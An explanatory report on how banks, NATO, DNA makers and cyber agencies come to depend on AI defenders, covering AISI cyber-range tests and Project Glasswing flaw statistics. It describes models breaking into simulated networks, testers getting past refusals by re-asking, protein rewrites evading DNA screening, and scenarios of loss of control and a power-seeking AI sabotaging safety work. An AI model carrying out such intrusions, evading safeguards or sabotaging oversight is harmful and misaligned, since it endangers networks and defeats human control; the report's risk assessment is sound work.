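# Dependence on AI systems for security and defence, and the risks it creates

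## What it means to depend on AI for protection

Banks, armies and cyber security agencies use artificial intelligence to detect and stop attacks. An AI defender is any AI system that detects, prevents or responds to attacks on behalf of people or institutions. Many AI defenders do little more than save a specialist some hours. Dependence starts when they do work that the institution no longer has the staff for, or that no human is fast enough to do. An institution depends on an AI defender if its protection would fall below an acceptable level without it, and nobody could quickly restore that protection by other means.

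Heavy use of AI and dependence on it look much the same from the outside, since both come with large contracts and confident press releases. The difference appears only when the AI stops working, gives wrong answers or becomes unavailable, as models from the US company Anthropic did in the suspension of June 2026.

### Where AI defends today

Much of the AI work in computer networks involves searching for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that intruders can use to get in. In November 2026 the US company OpenAI described how ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, had used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run. Fixes for all four have been released. ENISA and CERT-EU, the emergency response team for the EU's own institutions, also reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models, the most capable general AI models available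 at the time. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them as real. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it does not measure how many flaws the models missed.

Armies use AI systems for warning and targeting. NATO's main one is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. NATO's technical agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase in March 2025, Janes reported. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), called it the alliance's first AI-enabled system for commanding forces in war. According to an account in The Times, relayed by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал in *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals into one picture. Its computer vision software, which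 recognises objects in images, marks possible targets and troop movements on operators' screens. Maven then proposes courses of action, calculating which NATO forces are nearest, how long they would need to strike and how much fuel they would burn. The system would raise an alert if Russia moved elite airborne units towards the Baltic states.

Most companies that make synthetic DNA to order use software to guard against customers who want the genes of a toxin or a virus. The software compares each order with a database of known hazards, and when something matches, the company checks who the customer is. Since August 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, has supplied monthly test sets of 1,000 sequences, which DNA makers label "flag" or "no flag" and return for scoring.

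So far AI has done more to threaten the screening of DNA orders than to run it. Protein-design models can rewrite a dangerous protein so that it keeps its shape but its sequence looks unfamiliar. In the project behind *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, some screening tools missed these rewritten proteins. After patches, the tools caught on average 97% of the versions that computer models rated more likely to still work. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then cut the rewritten sequences into fragments, as a customer trying to evade screening might. Two of four patched tools still reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA letters), and newer versions of the other two did better than before. Tools that predict what a sequence does, regardless of what it looks like, are at an early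 stage, and Wittmann and colleagues found none ready for operational use.

AI plays a small part in screening DNA orders. A directory from the Center for Health Security lists a screening tool, UltraSEQ, that uses a learning algorithm to identify threats. The blog post *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) summarises a study in which Acelas and colleagues gave five language models 41 customer profiles to check. The best model passed 90% of the checks, against about 80% for human screeners, and the cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, with a person still making the final decision. This was a trial, and a DNA maker that lost every AI tool would still have its database of hazards. That database may not remain enough, however. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that closing the gaps in database comparison will likely require AI-powered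 tools.

AI can also monitor other AI. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes defensive agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, that would work in the same environment as the systems they monitor. One example is an automated laboratory in which machines design proteins and assemble DNA. A defensive model inside the process would compare every requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production if it found a toxin gene. Nouri presents this as a proposal, not a system already in use.

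### A test for dependence

The degree of dependence on AI for protection can be judged by what protection would disappear if the AI were suddenly gone, how long it would be missing, and who could restore it. This is mostly determined by the fallback, which is the people, tools and procedures that can take over when the AI defender is absent or wrong.

CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Researchers directed the search, tested the findings on real systems and verified what an attacker could do with them, while the AI sped up the analysis. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that these stopped the attacks it had seen. Without the AI, the same researchers would presumably have found fewer flaws or found them later, and a delay would have done some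 harm because attacks were already under way. But on this evidence CERT Polska does not depend on AI, because its team has the necessary skills and could continue by hand the same day if it lost access to the models.

Maven is harder to classify, because NATO is building a daily routine around it. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared to run on NATO's classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The most striking sign of dependence is that, in the account that 24 Канал relayed, 20 operators now do analysis that used to take about 2,000 specialists. If that is even roughly right, and the other 1,980 have moved on to different work, NATO could not replace Maven in a week. However, the outlet doesn't explain how the ratio was calculated, and such ratios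 tend to make the seller's product look good.

Some evidence points the other way. US Army Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, complained to Forces News in November 2026, in *Melting the frozen middle*, that some officers of his own rank would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". He calls this thinking dangerous. Under the test, however, it is somewhat reassuring, because officers who still do the job the old way are a fallback. NATO will lose that fallback if David converts them and nobody keeps practising the old methods.

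Who could restore Maven depends on which part fails. The platform accepts any AI model, including models from France's Mistral AI and the US company Meta, so NATO could replace one that became unavailable. The NCIA also has a classified environment where its own specialists can test and deploy models. None of this would help much if the platform itself became unavailable, because Palantir supplies it. France and Germany have voiced concern about relying on one American company, and *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research centre ICDS, argues that European allies need to be able to use AI in defence without the United States. NATO looks like a heavy user that is becoming dependent, most likely on the platform.

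People can no longer detect bank fraud at the speed banks have promised their customers. Nouri notes that banks rely on models to flag fraudulent transactions within milliseconds. This is machine speed, meaning action faster than people can review each step, and hiring more staff would not match it. A bank that lost its model could fall back on fixed rules, such as blocking large payments to new recipients, and accept more fraud and more angry customers. It could also go back on its promise and slow payments down until staff had time to check the doubtful ones. The defender of a network under fast attack cannot choose to slow down, because the attacker sets the pace.

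Applying the definition of dependence requires judging what counts as "acceptable" and "quickly", and the right judgement depends on what attackers do. If attackers adopt AI and attack ten times as often, the manual methods that adequately protected a network last year may no longer be sufficient. The network's owner can therefore become dependent on an AI defender without changing how the organisation uses it.

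### What 300 billion tokens a month can prove

The NCIA gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. These defenders use the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity, and develop and test fixes. OpenAI put the volume of NATO's use in November 2026 at up to 300 billion "raw input and output tokens" a month.

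A token is the unit in which a language model processes text. It can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. By that rule, 300 billion tokens are about 225 billion words. Reading that much in 30 days would take about 62,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day.

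The equivalent of 62,500 analysts is not a reliable measure of how much NATO depends on AI. An agent may send the same material to the model again at every step. If it resends a file of 100,000 tokens in each of 50 steps, it can use five million input tokens on a text of 75,000 words. Models also produce reasoning tokens, working notes that the user never sees, which count as output. "Up to" suggests a peak month rather than a typical one. Low prices also increase use. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services, though whether NATO gets a discount is not public.

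Applying the test requires different numbers: how many alerts would go unread without the models, how many people who once read them have left, and how many weeks a change of supplier would take. OpenAI's announcement gives none of these. The closest evidence is a remark by Dylan Browne, the NCIA's general manager, in Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*. Browne expects wider use to teach the agency about its own usage patterns and help it "evaluate competing solutions", which suggests that the agency still thinks it can change supplier. But Browne also says, in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, that the models detect new threats "at machine speed". A team that comes to rely on that speed will not find it easy to work without the models.

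Defenders also can't substitute just any model. CyberScoop reported that on one set of tasks, OpenAI's standard model, Sol, completed 1.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for defenders, completed 95%. Much of the gap presumably comes from refusals, because ordinary models have safeguards against helping hackers. A defender who lost access to GPT-5.6-Cyber but kept Sol might lose nearly all of the AI's help with those tasks.

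### How protection fails

The offence-defence balance is how much money and effort an attack takes compared with defending against it. If a cheap new cutter can cut every bicycle lock on the market, the balance shifts towards thieves, even though the locks are no weaker than before. In software, AI can shift the balance either way, because skill at finding flaws helps both the attackers who exploit them and the defenders who fix them.

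A single point of failure is one component whose failure disables the whole protection. A common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate protections, is harder to foresee. A household with an alarm, a camera and an electronic door lock from three makers may believe that it has three protections, until a power cut disables them all. Something similar could happen with AI defenders. According to CyberScoop, 16 large security providers, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Sophos, joined a programme that lets customers access OpenAI's models through their existing services. A company that buys from two of these providers for extra safety may find that both rely on the same model.

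The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. But the consequences change once commanders rely on AI to see, decide and act, because an enemy who tampers with its data, models or computers can damage their ability to do all three.

People can make a failure worse through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. For example, a driver may follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign. The AI may also be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

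Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes a sudden from a gradual loss of control. In the sudden version, a single, extremely capable AI acts against people before they can respond. Chin compares this with the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew the elected government. The comparison is relevant to AI used for defence because the danger came from an institution whose job was to protect the state. In the gradual version, people hand over more and more work and decisions until they can no longer take them back. Chin compares this with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off US share values. Prices fell and rebounded in under half an hour, but the markets had taken years to hand their trading over to machines. Chin acknowledges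 that the analogy is limited, because the crash killed no one and people kept their autonomy.

Those who favour relying on AI for protection, including Nouri, argue that AI-driven threats spread too fast for export controls and voluntary safeguards to contain, so society needs AI that can counter them. Critics answer that a society that cannot protect itself without AI has new weaknesses, because many defences can fail at once, a supplier or a state can withdraw them, and the AI may not stay under human control. OpenAI has conceded something to both sides. In a statement that CyberScoop quoted, the company said that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment", and also that getting such models to defenders is "crucial".

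## The argument that only AI can protect against AI

People who want society to rely on AI for protection usually start from what attackers will soon be able to do. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. AI that can do serious harm will reach attackers.
2. Attackers will use it at machine speed and on a large scale.
3. People cannot respond at that speed and scale.
4. Efforts to keep such AI away from attackers will not succeed for long.
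5. Therefore defenders must rely on AI.

"Rely on" could mean either heavy use or dependence, and the premises support heavy use much better.

### Who makes the argument

In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", issued a joint call to action. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months. They wrote that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. They added that attackers already use AI to move faster and that defenders "must do the same."

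Most of the advice that follows is older than AI, such as disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported software and rehearsing for a break-in. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies also say that resilience "cannot depend on a single solution or technology". They share the alarm about attackers and recommend AI, but they do not argue that only AI can protect against AI. They never claim that people are too slow to respond or that restricting access to AI will fail.

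Nouri comes closer to the full argument, starting with how containment fails. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but the Chinese company Huawei links many weaker chips together, and one such cluster outperformed Nvidia's H800 chip at running a large DeepSeek model. Developers' safeguards have gaps too. In Anthropic's own tests, its Opus 4 model produced detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses. Nouri therefore wants a "digital immune system" made of models that learn what normal activity looks like and act on deviations before people notice them. In a power grid, such a model might detect abnormal voltages at a substation and act before they damage the equipment.

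Nouri's comparison with immune systems does not address the fact that they sometimes attack the body they protect. A model that wrongly cut off a healthy substation would cause the kind of blackout it was meant to prevent. Nouri does want defensive models to meet the security standards of any national-security asset, and presents them as a third pillar alongside export controls and safeguards, so even this version of the argument does not rely on AI alone for protection.

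In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, the attacker is AI itself. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use AI to build more capable AI, which then helps build its successor. In the safety loop, people use AI that is still safe to make the next generation safe, above all by having it do alignment research, which tries to get AI to pursue the aims people intend. Carlsmith thinks disaster is likely if human researchers have to do all the safety work while AI speeds up everything else, at least if alignment is hard and developers do not hold back.

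The proposal also covers protecting the wider world, which makes it similar to Vitalik Buterin's programme for favouring defensive technology. AI could help prove mathematically that software is secure, watch for AI systems that have escaped control, and speed up the development of diagnostic tests and vaccines. This depends on what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", a stage at which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but still unable to overpower humanity. He is unsure whether this stage will exist or last long enough to be useful. People may also fail to tell good safety research from bad, and a power-seeking AI could sabotage safety work while doing other work well. Some researchers conclude that humans must first make radical progress on alignment without AI's help. Carlsmith replies that this would mean giving up the most powerful tool available before anyone has seriously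 tried to use it.

Much of what Carlsmith wants from AI would last even if the AI were withdrawn. A flaw that a model helped to fix would stay fixed, and a vaccine it helped to develop would still work. Nouri's substation, however, would immediately lose the protection the AI provided.

### What the UK's tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the premise about speed and scale in two ways. The simpler one tracks the length of task a model can handle. AISI collects hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and measures or estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

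AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from a little under threefold to almost sixfold. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

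These estimates are imprecise because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed human experts on only part of the set. Still, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which reduces the models' performance. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a limit.

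The amount of work that a model can do without help has grown, but these figures don't measure speed. A 16-minute task is one that takes a person 16 minutes, and the model may need more or less time.

AISI's other tests use ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. In the range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must steal data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the model must steal passwords, move between machines and take programs apart to see how they work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

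AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens. But AISI had planted a route through the network, which had no defenders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows some skill at breaking into networks but very little about the model's ability to evade defenders.

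AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network signs or encrypts internal traffic, keeps a separate workstation for administrators and runs automated protection on its machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not plant a way in. It gave the models one goal, to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password, and left them to work out how. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had done so. The Zero Energy run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity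 simulation*.

| Range | Model | Runs in which the whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
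| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and had mistakenly set up a router so that they could reach protected internal services from the start, though without login credentials. It had also turned off a set of Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, including one that protects login secrets. Software guarded the machines, but no person or AI was responding to alerts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports tests by the security company Irregular in September 2026, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets. The two results may differ because of AISI's mistake, or because the testers mean different things by "hardened".

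There is much better evidence that AI attackers could overwhelm human defenders by their number than by their speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a security team that noticed the intruder in the first hour would have had time to cut it off. But the median run cost only $168. An attacker could run a thousand at once for about $168,000, and no security team could investigate that many intruders as carefully as one.

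AISI's ranges did not test whether people can respond fast enough, because none of them had anyone to respond. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not show a model evading a capable security team. The third premise is therefore the least tested of the four, and it is the step from "attackers will have AI" to "defenders must have it too".

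### How long attackers can be kept waiting

Criminals do not yet have the models that solve cyber ranges in government laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on their own computers, where they can refuse requests and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Restrictions can therefore keep a capability from criminals for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

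AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, against about $85 with Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

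AISI's comparison covers models that match what the leading models could do by February 2026, before the jump in capability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open-weight developers may find that jump harder to copy. AISI and its US counterpart found that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Haigh nevertheless expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Restriction probably gives defenders between a few months and about a year to use the better models to find and fix many flaws, but it is not a permanent defence.

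Attackers may also not use the capabilities available to them. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Ciaran Martin (2025), a former head of the NCSC, argues in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* that predicted disasters so often fail to happen because the most destructive operations have taken years of preparation. He says this has limited them to a few skilled organisations, which have usually had reasons for restraint.

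That restraint may weaken as the work gets easier. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron expect AI to turn rare hacking expertise into a commodity, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security). They argue that an AI attacker need not be more skilled than the best humans if it can work faster or at a larger scale. They rightly call their predictions speculation. The absence of a catastrophe so far is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but the strongest models had safeguards during that period, so it is a poor guide to what happens once similar models circulate without them.

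### Comparing the expected losses

Suppose that all four premises are true. A defender still has to ask whether relying on AI will reduce losses overall. Let *a* be the probability of a serious attack in a given year and *L* the loss it would cause. Without AI, the expected loss is *a* × *L*. An AI defender averts a share *e* of that loss, but in any year there is also a probability *d* that the AI defence fails badly, causing an extra loss *M*. The expected loss with AI is then:

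*a* × (1 − *e*) × *L* + *d* × *M*

This is smaller than *a* × *L*, and reliance pays, when:

*a* × *e* × *L* > *d* × *M*

In an invented example where *a* is 0.2, *e* is 0.5 and *L* is 100, the AI defender prevents losses of 10 a year on average. If *d* is 0.02, the expected loss from a bad failure is 0.02 × *M*, which reaches 10 when *M* is 500. The defender should therefore rely on AI if *M* is below 500 but not if it is above 500, even though the AI works just as well in ordinary years.

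The premises about attackers all concern the left side of the inequality. If AI reaches more attackers and doubles the probability of an attack to 0.4, the AI defender saves 20 a year, and *M* would have to exceed 1,000 to reverse the conclusion. This is a reason to use more AI, but even if all those premises were proved, we would still know nothing about *d* or *M*.

The size of *M* depends on the fallback. In August 2023 Britain's air traffic control system failed comprehensively. Airlines cancelled and diverted many flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely because crews had backup communications and could fly manually. The system was not an AI defender, but a fallback would also limit the harm if an AI defender failed. Martin attributes aviation's good safety record to a general habit of not handing human safety entirely to computers. He names healthcare as the glaring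 exception, because a network failure there can disrupt the scheduling of life-saving operations.

*M* can grow even while the AI works perfectly. Staff who know the manual procedures leave, their replacements never practise them, and the tools they used go out of date. Carlsmith lists this danger as "harmful delegation", in which people who hand tasks to AI can become more reliant on it and worse at understanding what is happening, even when it behaves broadly as intended. Attackers also keep improving, so even a well-practised fallback protects less each year.

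To continue with invented numbers, suppose that *M* is 100 when the defender adopts AI and grows by half each year. It is 150 after one year, 225 after two, about 338 after three and about 506 after four. The decision to adopt AI was right at the time, but after four years it has become wrong, even though no incident has occurred.

*d* is very hard to estimate from experience. A defender with a 2% chance of a bad failure each year has about an 82% chance of seeing none in ten years. At 4%, which would halve the value of *M* at which the conclusion reverses, that chance is still about 66%. A decade without a bad failure therefore barely helps to distinguish a tolerable risk from one twice as large.

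The value of *e* should measure what AI adds to the best protection available without it, so it is easy to overstate. Suppose that faster updates and stronger logins would prevent 40 of the 100 in losses, and AI would halve the remaining 60. AI then saves 6 a year, not 10, and *M* needs to exceed only 300 to reverse the conclusion. Responding to the Five Eyes statement, Toby Murray, a professor of cyber security at the University of Melbourne, compared using AI before fixing the basics to getting "a robot guard dog to defend an unlocked door".

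### Equal gains and weaker defenders

Even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally, the gains do not cancel out, because different people receive them. A criminal can point a cheap agent at any target, while a school benefits from defensive AI only if it has the tools, someone to run them and time to install the fixes. Many small organisations have been fairly safe because attacking them was not worth a week of a skilled hacker's time. An attack that costs $168 and does not take a week of anyone's time removes that protection, even if banks and armies are as safe as before.

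Nouri's reply is to spread the defence through tools simple enough for organisations with small technical teams, independent testing so that buyers know the tools work, and public support for small utilities, schools and local governments. OpenAI's subsidies for defenders of essential services have the same aim. Small organisations also benefit when someone else uses AI to fix software they also use. For example, after CERT Polska's researchers found flaws in MikroTik's equipment, any owner could install the fixes without using AI.

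But somebody still has to install the updates. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, which is hard for a school with one part-time technician, and some old equipment cannot be updated at all. So the reply holds only to the extent that the people responsible for updates get help, and for many of them the realistic option is an AI service that handles the updates without them.

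That would make the weakest defenders the most dependent. *M* measures how much worse off a defender is because it relied on AI, and a small water company that had almost no protection before has little to lose at first if the AI fails. But if the company later feels safe enough to connect more of its pumps to the internet or to remove the hand-operated valves, a failure would leave it worse off than if it had never had the AI.

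### Granting the premises without accepting dependence

A defender can accept that attackers will get dangerous AI, that they will use it on a large scale and that restrictions will not last, and still decline to become dependent on AI. Haigh's position is close to this. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, and he expects similar open models within about a year. But he also says that the tools and standards that can protect the country from AI-powered attacks already exist. He advises taking services offline if they don't need to be on the internet, replacing passwords with passkeys, retiring equipment that nobody can update, and keeping tested backups. Speed matters much less for measures like these, because defenders take them before an attack begins.

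Zero Energy is a problem for this view. The network already had many of the controls that security agencies recommend, and Haigh suggested that it may be more secure than many real ones, but with no one watching it, both Astra models still got through. A large organisation may also need AI to follow the advice to fix flaws within hours, because that pace is hard to keep up by hand across thousands of systems. Haigh is probably right that most organisations would gain more from the basics than from anything new, but the tests give less support to the idea that the basics are enough.

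The premise about human speed needs more care, because machines can react quickly without being intelligent. Martin notes that trains should stop when railway signals fail, and this doesn't require a language model. A network can likewise disconnect any computer that tries to use a decoy account, since no honest user has a reason to use it. Fixed rules like these are fast, cheap and easy to understand, although a clever attacker can learn to avoid them. The case for AI is strongest where a fixed rule fails and a person would be too slow, and defenders probably do need it against an agent that changes its methods while it spreads through thousands of machines.

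Even there, a defender can need AI today without letting everything else decay. In the invented example, a defender who keeps the fallback in good order might hold *M* at 100 instead of letting it rise to 500. With *d* at 0.02, that saves 0.02 × 400, or 8 a year, almost as much as the 10 a year that the AI itself saves. The defender should therefore be willing to spend up to 8 a year on people and procedures that sit idle most of the time.

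## How much protection AI gives in cyber security

The share of losses that an AI defender averts, *e* in the inequality above, is hard to measure because it depends on attacks that never succeed. Companies and agencies mostly publish counts of software flaws instead. But a flaw that a model finds remains until someone confirms it, writes and tests a fix, and installs the fix on the systems that run the software.

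One of the four flaws that ENISA and CERT-EU found with OpenAI's models was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software flaws. According to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*, the program did not check whether somebody had already used a link for activating or recovering an account. An attacker with an old link could potentially reset the password and take over the account. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. A fix is available, but anyone running an affected version remains vulnerable until they update.

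### Finding flaws

AI has made the biggest difference in finding software flaws. A model can read source code continuously, suggest where a check is missing and try to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. People still choose which software the model examines.

The best-known results come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 so that defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* says that over forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, belong to the coalition and may use the model only for defence. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within a month. Cloudflare,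 which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

The total of 10,000 flaws is Anthropic's own figure, and outsiders cannot check it. The company is sensibly withholding the details so that attackers cannot use them before the fixes are out. But it also sells the model, and its update does not include the number of flaws that the partners have confirmed or fixed.

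Anthropic reports a separate scan in which it used Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. On a smaller scale, British government departments found more than 400 flaws in AI hackathons and have patched hundreds of them (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*).

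None of these programmes can count the flaws the models missed, because nobody knows how many there were. The US defence research agency DARPA avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and the competing AI systems had to find and repair them without human help. Because the organisers knew what they had planted, they could count what the systems missed. However, planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, and the contestants did not have to keep a live service running while they made repairs.

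### Confirming that they are real

Work starts to pile up when suspected flaws have to be confirmed. For each one in the open-source scan, a reviewer tries to reproduce it, reassesses how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the software's maintainers. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Six independent security companies did most of the checking, so these figures are better evidence than the partners' total, although Anthropic published them.

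The ENISA and CERT-EU review of 27 software projects had an even higher rate, with maintainers confirming 95% of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed. These figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in them, but maintainers know their own software and have little reason to exaggerate its faults. The sample is small and excludes any suspected flaws they did not assess. If the agencies' staff had already discarded the weakest suggestions, the models raised more false alarms than the 95% implies.

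Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file transfer tool curl, had a much worse experience. He received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 of them by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Nineteen of the 34 were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity. Curl may be an unusually hard case because experts have examined it for decades. When a program has few real flaws left, false alarms make up a larger share of a model's reports.

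The models also overrate how serious the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, so he also has a commercial interest in this problem. The overrating still matters, because the ratings don't much help a maintainer with limited time choose what to fix if nine in ten reports are marked urgent.

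In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything, and it has launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. This has moved some of the reviewing from Anthropic to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Delay also wastes work, as with the 18 flaws Garrity found that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

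### Writing and testing the fix

The fix for Vulnerability-Lookup could be as simple as recording that someone has used a link and refusing it the second time. A model can draft this change, but someone then has to check that it removes the flaw, does not lock out users who click twice, and works with the rest of the program. Models can help with these tests, but the maintainer is responsible for the result. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked the company to slow its reports.

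The number of fixes has grown far more slowly than the number of suspected flaws. The table combines Anthropic's figures, a June count from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and Garrity's counts from the ledger.

| Open-source scan, 2026 | Suspected flaws | Reported to maintainers | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 |
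| November | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. Garrity gets a lower figure, about 0.6%, by dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 suspected flaws. That is too harsh, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Even the 4% figure may be unfair, since more than half of the reports entered the ledger after September and finders conventionally allow 90 days for a fix. But maintainers had about 2,300 reports by September, and two months later the ledger listed only 217 fixes, less than a tenth of that number.

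The ledger probably misses some fixes. In September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 flaws fixed, more than twice the ledger's count, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Doubling the November figure would still leave more than 90% of the reported flaws open.

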